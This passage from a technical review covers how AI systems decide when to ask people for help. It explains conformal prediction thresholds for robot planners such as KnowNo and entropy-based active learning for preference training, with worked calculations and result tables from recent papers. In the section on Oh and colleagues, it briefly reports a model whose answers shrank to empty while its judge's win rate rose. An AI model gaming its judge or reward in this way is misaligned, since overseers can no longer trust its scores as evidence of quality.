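A reset takes two extra runs of the model and none of the user's time, so it can be worth trying even when it helps only occasionally. But it can only reorganise what the user has already written. In the simulation, later messages supplied any missing details. If a real user never mentions a detail, the model has to guess or ask.

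## Setting the threshold by a guaranteed success rate

The cost rule requires users to say how bad a mistake is compared with a question, which they often can't do. It may be easier for them to choose a success rate, such as 85 per cent, and use labelled examples to work out how often the system has to ask to reach it. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that does this by turning a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one at the chosen rate. The system can then act when the set has one option and ask a person when it has several.

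### How KnowNo decides

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this method to a robot planner called KnowNo. A user might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo responds in four steps:

1. A language model writes four different next steps, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave", labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
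2. The model reads the list and computes a next-token probability for each letter. KnowNo rescales these to add up to one.
3. Every option whose probability reaches a cutoff goes into the *prediction set*.
4. If the set has exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the set to a person and asks them to choose.

Scoring a letter instead of a sentence avoids the length problem, since each letter is one token. Having the model write options that differ in meaning also removes most of the uncertainty about wording, as semantic entropy does. However, the list contains only actions the model generated. Option E covers the case where the right action is missing, and the person then supplies it.

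### Computing the cutoff

The cutoff comes from cases that people have labelled with the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for one-step tasks. Each case gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model had nearly ruled out the right answer. With n cases and an error limit of ε, the method sorts the scores and takes the one at rank

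k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

For 400 cases and a limit of 15 per cent, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so the method takes the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the cutoff is 0.30.

This works because the score of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 401 when added to the 400 old ones. It therefore has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or 85.04 per cent, of being no higher than the 341st smallest old score. Whenever that happens, the model assigns the right option a probability of at least 0.30, so the option is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated.

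The 85 per cent is an average over all possible sets of 400 cases. If a particular set happens to be easy, the cutoff will be too high for later cases. With 400 cases, the true success rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter internal limit, which gives a 99 per cent chance that the cutoff from their set meets the target rate. By their formula, a 15 per cent limit requires roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

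### Set size compared with entropy

KnowNo uses next-token probabilities, but its rule is not an entropy threshold. With a cutoff of 0.30, it makes these decisions:

| Probabilities of the options | Entropy | Options in the set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.23 nats | 1 | act |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.69 nats | 2 | ask |

No entropy threshold could produce both decisions, because any threshold that triggers a question in the second case also triggers one in the first. By the model's own probabilities, acting would be wrong 40 per cent of the time in the first case and 45 per cent in the second. The risk is slightly lower in the first case, but the entropy is higher because it also depends on how widely the remaining probability is spread.

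With a cutoff of 0.30, KnowNo asks a human for help when the second most probable option has a probability of at least 0.30, or when no option reaches 0.30. If the cutoff is above 0.5, two options can't both reach it, so KnowNo asks only when the most probable option falls below the cutoff.

Set size and entropy are related on average. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, use a result by Correia and colleagues that gives an upper limit on entropy from the average set size. For five options, 400 labelled cases and a 15 per cent error limit, the formula is approximately

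average entropy ≤ 0.80 + 0.85 ln(average set size)

The upper limit on entropy is 0.80 nats if the sets average one option and 1.39 nats if they average two. The formula adds nothing once the sets average more than about 2.6 options, because the entropy of five options can't exceed 1.61 nats. The limit applies to the entropy of the true probabilities, averaged over cases, so a single case can have one option in its set and a model entropy of 1.23 nats.

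Chan and colleagues used the size of the prediction set instead of entropy to choose questions in Twenty Questions, where one model guesses what another has picked. The guessing model's entropy hardly changed as it collected answers, so entropy was a poor guide to what to ask next. Choosing questions expected to shrink the prediction set led to better guesses after fewer questions.

### What the guarantee covers

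KnowNo guarantees that the robot will end up with a correct plan in at least 85 per cent of new cases, including those where it asks for help. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so a cutoff found in one kitchen may not suit another. The text the model reads must also describe the scene correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the step.

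The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly every time. If the robot asks in 60 per cent of cases and the person is wrong in 5 per cent of those, the success rate can fall from 85 to 82 per cent.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average success rate across all cases. If three quarters of instructions are clear and the robot always succeeds on them, it could fail on 60 per cent of the ambiguous ones and still reach 85 per cent overall. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases where the robot acts alone. If the robot fails in 15 per cent of all cases, asks for help in 60 per cent, and fails only when it doesn't ask, it is wrong in 37.5 per cent of the cases it handles alone.

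If a model is confidently wrong in a tenth of cases, giving the right option a probability below 0.01, KnowNo can miss every one of these errors and still meet its target. If this happens in a fifth of cases, the 341st smallest score is above 0.99, so the cutoff drops below 0.01 and the robot has to ask about almost everything.

### Tasks with several steps

An 85 per cent guarantee for each step isn't enough for a longer task, since three independent steps would all succeed only 61 per cent of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

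Ren and colleagues solve this by treating the whole task as one case and scoring it by the step where the right option has the lowest probability. If the right options in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The method finds the cutoff from these scores as before, and the robot applies it at every step. If the least probable right option reaches the cutoff, the right options at the other steps do too, so the guarantee covers the entire task.

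The guarantee holds even though the labelled tasks include only situations that follow from right actions. As long as each set contains the right option, the robot either takes it alone or gets it from the person, so it stays in situations like the labelled ones. If a set omits the right option, the task counts as a failure whatever happens afterwards.

When a step has several right options, such as bringing either of two soft drinks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. In longer tasks, the proof holds only if the person also chooses that option, even when they would prefer the other drink.

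Teams of robots have many more options to choose from, since five robots with ten possible actions each have 100,000 combinations. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) has the robots choose in turn, each with its own prediction set, so the user can see which robot needs help. When a set has several options, the planner can first try a different order of robots, and it asks a person only if that keeps failing.

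### Tests on real robots

In one test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to the preferences of a simulated person, who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. Ren and colleagues told the model only some of these preferences and set a target success rate of 75 per cent. They ran 50 trials with KnowNo and 50 with a simpler rule, which adds options one by one, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a set level.

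| Method | Right plan | Task success | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.76 | 0.74 | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler rule | 0.76 | 0.72 | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came very close to its target and asked for help less often than the simpler rule, even though Ren and colleagues had tuned that rule's level in simulation to match KnowNo's planning success. When they set the level to 75 per cent without tuning, the simpler rule asked for help on 87 per cent of steps. But KnowNo still interrupted the person in nearly every trial.

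The test did not include a baseline that asked for help at random, but the figures allow a rough estimate of how one would have done. If each trial has three equally difficult, independent steps, a plan success rate of 41 per cent without help means that the robot gets about 74 per cent of steps right. Asking at random on 58 per cent of steps would then produce a correct plan in about 71 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent for KnowNo. With 50 trials, a difference of five points could easily be chance.

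A test in an office kitchen allows a simpler estimate, because each task had only one planning step. The robot had a correct plan 62 per cent of the time without help and 87 per cent with KnowNo, which asked for help on 67 per cent of tasks. Asking on a random 67 per cent of tasks would also give about 87 per cent, if the person could always supply the right answer. This comparison is slightly unfair to KnowNo, whose helper chooses from the prediction set. One likely reason KnowNo did no better than random asking is that many of its questions were about ambiguous instructions where the robot's first guess would have been right by luck. Calibration determined roughly how many questions the robot needed to ask to reach the target, but this test gives no evidence that it asked about the right tasks.

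Only 76 per cent of the kitchen tasks succeeded physically, although the target was 85. The guarantee covers the plan, not its execution.

### Why a worse model asks more

A worse model gives the correct options lower probabilities on the labelled cases. This raises the scores and lowers the cutoff, so more options meet it and the robot asks more often. Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.70 for one model and 0.92 for another. The cutoffs are then 0.30 and 0.08, and a robot using the second model asks whenever at least two options have a probability of 0.08 or more. If a model gave all five options a probability of 0.2 in every case, every set would contain all five and the robot would always ask.

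Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, without running the robot. GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B, whatever they contained. It still had a right plan 87 per cent of the time, but it needed help on 86 per cent of tasks, compared with 67 per cent for PaLM 2. An overconfident model asks less under a fixed entropy threshold, but under KnowNo it asks the helper more, provided that someone recalibrates the cutoff for the new model. KnowNo doesn't limit the number of questions, because it doesn't take into account the burden of answering them.

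Overconfidence also made the system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) ask too many questions. The cutoff had to be very low to include right options that the model had almost ruled out, so many wrong options passed too. Having the model list what the user might mean before scoring the options reduced this problem. For example, if the user wants a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", the model considers both a left-handed and a right-handed user.

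Yuan and colleagues also dropped KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. The options are these descriptions and "none of the above". If several options pass the cutoff, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take the controls, then learns from the correction. When placing a cup, the robot needed a person for an average of 6 per cent of each run, compared with 16 per cent for a method that asks for help when several trained copies of the robot's controller disagree.

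The calibration set had only 80 cases, for a target success rate of 85 per cent. At that size, the true success rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, more than twice as much as with 400 cases.

### When conditions change

The guarantee can fail when a system moves to a new setting. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested this with agents that follow written directions through buildings. Like KnowNo, its method gives each route one score based on the worst step, but it also allows routes of different lengths and adjusts for the agent's confidence at each step.

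When they split routes from the same buildings at random, the share of routes on which every set contained the right move was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in buildings the agents had trained in and tested in new ones, only one of six combinations of agent and dataset met the target. The average share of steps whose set contained the right move stayed above the target, but the sets were large. With a 90 per cent target, one agent's sets averaged 6.7 moves, compared with 2.6 for a standard method that treats each step as a separate case and included the right move at only 85 per cent of steps.

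Feliren and colleagues also tried a version that learned to adjust the scores using six features of each step, including entropy. It produced larger sets but did not consistently cover more right moves.

To test the sets as a trigger, they simulated a helper who always gave the right move. The number of moves in the set determined when the agent asked:

| Ask when the set has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
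|---|---|---|
| never | 0% | 71.2% |
| more than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| more than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| more than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

This gives an operator a useful range of choices, but Feliren and colleagues found these limits by trying them on the test routes. Another agent would ask a different number of questions at the same limit.

One remedy for changed conditions is to give more weight to the labelled cases that most resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meanings of old and new prompts. It needs no labels from the new setting, but it needs enough prompts to estimate how the two settings differ. Another is to keep adjusting the rule during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies systems that get only partial feedback on their decisions,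 and tests them with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B on streams of 30,000 questions that switch between two question sets.

### Free-form answers

KnowNo can include the right answer in every set because option E stands for everything not on the list. Methods for open questions usually build their sets from sampled answers and have no such option, so no cutoff can include a right answer that wasn't sampled.

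Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured how much this matters. He sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and calibrated the sets to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they did for three sets of factual questions:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
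| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 53% | 37% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81% | 49% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 68% | 37% | 21% |

These are exactly the shares of questions for which at least one sample was right. The sets already contained a right answer whenever the model had sampled one, so a looser cutoff would not have helped. Even the larger Qwen3 32B produced a right answer for only 37 per cent of the SimpleQA questions.

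A small set therefore does not make it safe to act without asking. On OpenNQ, another collection of factual questions, Qwen3 8B's sets averaged 1.20 answers, so at least 80 per cent of them had a single answer. But only 70 per cent of all the sets contained the right answer. A system that acted on every single-answer set without asking would get at least a tenth of all questions wrong.

Azizi tried two ways to address this. The first uses a classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the right answer will be among the samples, and selects questions where the guarantee is more realistic. On those questions, the sets contained the right answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent overall, but still well short of 90 per cent. The second adds an "abstain" option, similar to KnowNo's option E, when the right answer is probably missing. Counting justified abstentions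 as successes raised the average to 92 per cent, but the system abstained on 46 per cent of questions, and only 57 per cent of those abstentions were justified.

### Token entropy as the score

Conformal prediction works with any score, including token entropy, but a poor score makes the prediction sets too large to be useful. *TECP* (Xu and Lu, 2025) sampled ten answers to each question and scored each answer by the sum of its token entropies. It kept only questions with at least one right answer among the ten. This removes the problem Azizi measured, but it can't be done in real use, where nobody has marked the answers.

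The sets kept about nine of the ten answers with a 10 per cent error limit, about five with a 50 per cent limit and about one with a 90 per cent limit. These sizes were nearly identical for all six models and both question sets. Discarding answers at random would produce the same sizes, so they are no evidence that entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. The same sizes would also appear if almost all the sampled answers were right, or if the calibration used all of the answers instead of only the right ones. With a 10 per cent limit, a trigger based on these sets would send nearly every question to a human.

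Other papers use different scores. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) calibrates a version of semantic entropy to decide whether to answer and which sampled answers to show the user. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) replaces output probabilities with a score computed from the model's internal representations.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared a conformal threshold on token entropy with two trained classifiers. The robot's model outputs movements as tokens, so each step has a series of entropies. The classifiers take this series as input, along with three other uncertainty measures for each token. One learned from an expert's judgement of whether each step needed help, and the other only from whether the whole run succeeded.

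| Trigger | Steps with a request, successful runs | Steps with a request, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal entropy threshold | 3.1% | 11.8% |
| Classifier trained on steps | 4.7% | 47.2% |
| Classifier trained on whole runs | 0.8% | 10.5% |

In failed runs, the classifier trained on steps asked for help four times as often as the entropy threshold did, and in successful runs it asked only slightly more often. Asking at more steps of a failed run isn't always better, because some of them need no help, but this classifier also asked earlier, after an average of 5.6 steps instead of 6.9. The classifier trained on whole runs asked about as rarely in failed runs as the entropy threshold did, which suggests that the expert's labels for individual steps explain much of the difference.

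## Active learning: choosing which examples people should label

In active learning, a model can score thousands of examples before people label any, because training labels aren't needed the moment the model is uncertain. People can then use their limited time to label the examples likely to teach it most. The oldest approach is to pick the examples the model is most uncertain about. In training chat assistants, where people often label by comparing two answers, picking by entropy has rarely done much better than picking at random.

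### Uncertainty sampling and committees

Lewis and Gale described *uncertainty sampling* in 1994, in work on text classifiers. The learner trains on a few labelled examples, selects the unlabelled ones it is least certain about for people to label, then retrains and repeats the process. Suppose a classifier separates sports stories from other news. If it gives a story a 0.5 probability of being about sport, the prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the story goes to a person. At 0.98, the entropy is only 0.10 nats, and the story isn't sent because a label would almost certainly confirm the prediction.

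A *committee* is a group of models trained separately on the same task. People label the examples on which the models disagree, and this disagreement is often measured by mutual information. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this method would skip a story to which every model gives a probability of 0.5, because the models agree.

Either method can work on a pool or a stream. With a pool, the learner ranks the whole collection and takes as many examples as the budget allows, so it needs no threshold. With a stream, examples arrive one at a time and the learner has to decide whether to request a label for each before seeing the next, as the entropy triggers for translation and contextual bandits do. A stream suits a system already in use, but if the threshold is too low, the learner can use up the budget on mildly uncertain examples before the useful ones arrive. Ranking a pool avoids this but requires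 scoring many examples that nobody will label.

### Why the most uncertain example may teach little

An example can have high entropy because the labels themselves are noisy. This is common with preference labels, for which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts the agreement between labellers at 60 to 75 per cent. If each person picks the more popular answer with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so these rates correspond to a p of about 0.72 to 0.85. A model that had learned these probabilities exactly would still have an entropy of 0.42 to 0.59 nats per label, out of a maximum of 0.69. Ranking by total entropy would mostly select the comparisons that people disagree about.

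Some uncertain examples are outliers. A garbled prompt may produce very high entropy, but a label for it won't help the model answer anything users normally ask.

Other high-scoring examples are near copies of each other. Labelling teams work in parallel, so the learner usually has to choose hundreds of examples before it gets any labels. If one comparison scores highly, so do the ones that resemble it, even though labelling the first would make most of the other labels unnecessary. When Melo and colleagues chose a batch of 320 comparisons by committee disagreement alone, the same prompt sometimes appeared more than ten times.

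Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built artificial data on which uncertainty sampling did worse than all five other methods, including random selection. Of the 100 comparisons, 40 were close calls that all depended on the same feature, and the other 60 were easy but varied. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the close calls and left the model's predictions uncertain for many of the easy ones.

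### Entropy and certainty in preference training

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, tested entropy as a way of choosing preference labels. They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the other less so. DPO doesn't train a separate model to score answers. Instead, the change in an answer's probability since training began acts as its score:

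r(x, y) = β ln(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, p the current model's probability, p₀ the original model's, and β a constant, here 0.2. If training has made one answer 148 times as probable and left another unchanged, their scores are 1 and 0. The model's implied probability that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73 per cent.

Muldrew and colleagues tried two selection scores. The first is the entropy over whole answers, estimated from eight samples:

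H ≈ −(1/8) Σ ln p(yₙ | x)

Like other sums over tokens, this score tends to favour long answers. The second score, *preference certainty*, is the gap between the scores of two sampled answers. A large gap means the model strongly favours one of them.

The combined method used both. For summaries of Reddit posts, each round had four steps:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and keep the 2,048 with the highest entropy.
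2. Generate two answers to each and keep the 128 pairs with the largest gap in score.
3. Get a label for each of these pairs.
4. Retrain the original model on all the labels collected so far.

The models were small, with about 800 million parameters. One wrote positive film reviews and the other wrote the summaries. GPT-4 provided all the labels and also judged the results, comparing the reviews with those of the original model and the summaries with ones that people had written. These are average win rates over nine runs:

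| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews, 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries, 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Entropy alone barely differed from random selection, and the small differences in its favour could be chance. Certainty did better on reviews. Adding entropy to certainty helped on reviews when more examples were labelled, but it didn't help consistently on summaries, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend certainty alone.

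Labeling pairs on which the model is already sure can expose confident mistakes, which an entropy trigger misses. When Muldrew and colleagues compared the model's predictions with GPT-4's labels, they found many such mistakes among the pairs chosen by certainty.

They also argue that confident mistakes produce large training updates. DPO scales each update by the probability the model gave to the wrong ranking. A pair ranked with 88 per cent confidence gets a weight of 0.88 if the ranking was wrong and 0.12 if it was right, while a pair ranked with 50 per cent confidence gets 0.5 either way. Based on this weight alone, confident pairs produce larger updates on average only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. Larger differences between the two answers in these pairs, or something else, may therefore have contributed.

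The certainty score is also useless in the first round. Before training, p equals p₀, so every answer scores zero and every pair has a gap of zero. In line with this, all the methods did about equally well with the first 128 labels.

The method may work less well when people provide the labels. When GPT-4 was asked twice about 50 pairs, it gave the same label over 90 per cent of the time, which suggests its labels were fairly clean. With noisier human labels, some pairs on which the model seems confidently wrong would actually be mislabelled, and DPO would give these pairs large weights too.

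### Near ties or clear favourites

Other researchers argue for choosing pairs of answers that the model cannot rank confidently. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) studies this for *reward models*, which learn from preference labels to score answers. It compares an easy pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. In a simple reward model, the information in a comparison depends on how much the answers differ in the features the model uses and on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent, 0.09 at 90 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent.

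But two nearly identical answers are also evenly matched, and comparing them gives almost no information. The best pairs are evenly matched answers that differ a lot. *D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics, selects a batch of such pairs that also covers many different features. Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods with three language models and found that D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results. Choosing the most evenly matched pairs or the most lopsided ones worked less well. The tests used existing reward models in place of human labellers.

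Zhao and Jun combine closeness with uncertainty about how close the pair really is. Their method estimates the difference in reward between two answers and puts a confidence interval around it. It then selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink most before it excluded zero, which is when the model can say with confidence which answer is better. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Half-width of interval | Shrinkage needed |
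|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose pair B, which is nearest to a tie. A method that always picks the widest interval would choose pair A. Zhao and Jun's method chooses pair C.

Zhao and Jun tested their method on existing human labels of how helpful and harmless answers are, training only a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed language model. The method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection, although uncertainty sampling eventually did about as well after a slow start. The stream-based alternative selects the first pair whose interval extends below a set level. Zhao and Jun always subtracted the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's, so this rule used information about the label that a real system wouldn't have. Even so, their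 method had its largest advantage over this rule when they used the trained scoring layers to pick the best of eight answers.

The choice between near ties and clear favourites seems to depend partly on what the labels are for. Near ties help a reward model learn where people's preferences change. An assistant trained directly on the pairs also needs good answers to imitate and bad ones to avoid, and these are easier to tell apart when the difference in quality is large. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty estimates to find pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. They report that this can match or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

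### BAL-PM: disagreement and variety

Melo and colleagues address noise and near copies together with a method called BAL-PM. It repeatedly adds the pair with the highest value of

disagreement + β × variety

where β is now a constant that balances the two terms. Disagreement is the mutual information from a committee of small networks that all use the features of one large language model. Since the large model never changes, it has to process each example only once, and retraining the committee takes little computation.

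The variety term also uses entropy, but of the chosen prompts rather than the next token. A prompt's variety is high when it lies in a sparse region of the model's feature space and few chosen prompts are nearby. With the paper's settings, the first chosen neighbour lowers a prompt's variety by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3, and so on. The method can make this adjustment as soon as it picks a prompt, without waiting for the label, so near copies score lower within the same batch.

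Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that people had already labelled. They gave the method a pair's label only after it had chosen that pair. It needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on other Reddit posts. On news articles, which weren't in the training data, it needed 68 per cent fewer. The reduction on Reddit stayed at 31 to 33 per cent when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with much larger ones.

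Both terms contributed. Without the variety term, the method did no better than random selection on Reddit. Replacing committee disagreement with total entropy also made it much worse, as one would expect with such noisy labels. Selecting pairs by the language model's perplexity did worse than BAL-PM, so a text's perplexity is apparently a poor indicator of how well a model predicts people's opinions of that text.

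The pool contained only about 14,000 different prompts, so each appeared in six or seven pairs on average. Random selection therefore picked many repeats too, and the saving might be smaller in a pool where every prompt is different. Melo and colleagues measured only how well the committee predicted preferences, not how much a chat assistant trained with its help would improve.

### When random selection won

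*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to entropy-based selection. It compared random selection with a method that closely follows Muldrew and colleagues' combined one, using the same number of labels for each. The method first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in score. Training was *online*, meaning the model kept learning from comparisons of its own latest answers.

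Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to be harmless, be helpful or follow general instructions. Three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5 provided the labels instead of people. The researchers also used the judge that provided the labels to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training. They repeated each experiment three times.

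Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge:

| Task | Model | Judge | Random | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 mini | 0.855 | 0.785 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 0.851 | 0.664 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5 mini | 0.685 | 0.651 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 nano | 0.534 | 0.491 |
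| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.490 |

A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement, so active selection barely helped on the instruction task. It also took 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time would matter less with human labellers, who need much longer than three minutes to read a batch of answers, but any delay is hard to justify when the result is worse.

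Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pretraining that preference training mostly adjusts their style. If so, almost any sample of a model's own answers would be informative, and a random sample would also be varied. This could explain a tie between active and random selection, but active selection did clearly worse with the GPT-5 judges, so the selected pairs must have been less useful than average. Perhaps the model had already ranked most of the confident pairs correctly, so their labels produced only small updates. The experiment didn't test entropy and the score gap separately, so we can't tell which caused the problem.

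Active selection did better in some experiments where training damaged the model. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma, Beaver | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
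| Harmlessness, Gemma, DeBERTa | 0.789 | 0.974 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Llama, DeBERTa | 0.737 | 0.965 | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Instructions, Llama, DeBERTa | 0.807 | 0.439 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Beaver and DeBERTa are two of the reward models. In the first three rows, active selection appears to prevent collapse, but the last row shows the opposite. Results varied widely between the three runs. For example, the figures for random selection in the first row could come from one run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed. Three runs are too few to show that either method is safer.

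The win rates from these judges are also poor evidence of quality. In one experiment with Beaver, Gemma's answers got shorter until they were all empty, yet its win rate rose above 0.70. An active learner that depends on such a judge can therefore choose its questions well and still learn to give empty answers.

### Gains on reasoning problems

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, still found gains from active selection. They trained models on school arithmetic, competition maths and physics, where answers are right or wrong. Their method samples eight answers to each problem and treats the most common one as better than the least common one. It then divides the problems into three groups:

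- If the samples mostly disagree, the problem may go to the labeller, with the least consistent ones first.
- If the samples mostly agree but the problem is unlike those the labeller has confirmed, it may go to the labeller too, in case the model is consistently wrong.
- The model trains on the remaining consistent answers without checking them.

The model also writes new problems similar to ones it got right, and trains on its consistent answers to those. GPT-5, which had access to the correct answers, labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. The table shows final accuracy in per cent. "Selection only" is COACT without the unchecked answers and new problems. Xu and colleagues tested this version only on Llama.

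| Model and task | Random | Entropy | Entropy and certainty | Selection only | Full COACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | 34.6 | 36.6 | 39.4 | 36.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 12.1 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, physics | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, arithmetic | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.6 | – | 94.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | – | 75.7 |
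| Qwen3 4B, physics | 44.1 | 47.8 | 52.5 | – | 54.0 |

Full COACT did best on every task, but much of its advantage came from the extra training data. On arithmetic with Llama, it beat random selection by 9.0 percentage points, and selection alone accounted for only 1.8 of them. On competition maths, selection alone was no better than random.

Entropy beat random selection in five of the six cases, usually by two points or less. Combining entropy with certainty helped more, especially in physics. However, Xu and colleagues describe their certainty baseline as choosing pairs with low confidence, whereas Muldrew and colleagues' score favours high confidence. If the baseline was implemented as described, these gains support asking people about pairs where the model has only a slight preference, rather than a clear one.

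The check for consistent mistakes is more promising. In the last round with Llama, 83 to 87 per cent of the consistent answers it sent to the labeller were wrong, compared with 70 to 74 per cent of the answers chosen from the same group for being least consistent. The method worked best when only four or five of the eight samples had to agree for an answer to count as consistent. Even so, selecting unfamiliar answers caught errors that agreement between samples would have missed.

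### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in who provided the labels, how many there were and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Labels from | Number of labels | Result compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | up to 768 | entropy about equal, certainty somewhat better |
| Melo and colleagues | people, in existing data | up to 24,000 | 33 to 68% fewer labels needed |
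| Oh and colleagues | reward models and GPT-5 | about 10,000 or more | worse in 17 of 27 comparisons |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 with correct answers | 1,200 | entropy slightly better, full method clearly better |

The number of labels probably explains part of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues' training settings imply at least 10,000 labels per run, enough for a random sample to cover most kinds of prompt. Muldrew and colleagues used far fewer. On reviews, selecting by certainty beat random selection by six percentage points with 256 labels and by two with 768. The gap may have shrunk partly because the win rates were approaching their maximum.

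The benefit of careful selection also seems to depend on how much the model still has to learn about the task, rather than on how modern it is. On arithmetic, the gap between the best and worst methods was 9.0 points for Llama 3 8B, which started at 24 per cent, but only 1.3 points for Qwen3 4B, which started at 88. This fits Oh and colleagues' explanation that strong models gain little from careful selection. But Qwen3 4B still gained from it in physics, where it started at 36 per cent.

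Online training is a less likely explanation, because Muldrew and colleagues also tried updating the model once per batch without restarting, and selecting by certainty still clearly beat random selection on film reviews.

The kind of label may matter more. Someone who sees the solution to a maths problem can reliably label the correct answer even when the model is very uncertain, whereas a preference between two harmless replies may depend on who is asked. Choosing examples by entropy is therefore more likely to yield useful labels for maths than for matters of taste, where BAL-PM had to discount shared uncertainty and avoid repeats to beat random selection.

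None of the four studies collected new labels from people, so they can't show whether the selected pairs take longer to judge than random ones, or whether people make more mistakes on them. A labelling project could test this by choosing part of every batch at random, then comparing the random and selected pairs on judging time, agreement between labellers and improvement in the trained model. If the selected pairs take twice as long to judge, a method that needs a third fewer labels would take a third more of people's time.

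## Clarifying questions from assistants and agents

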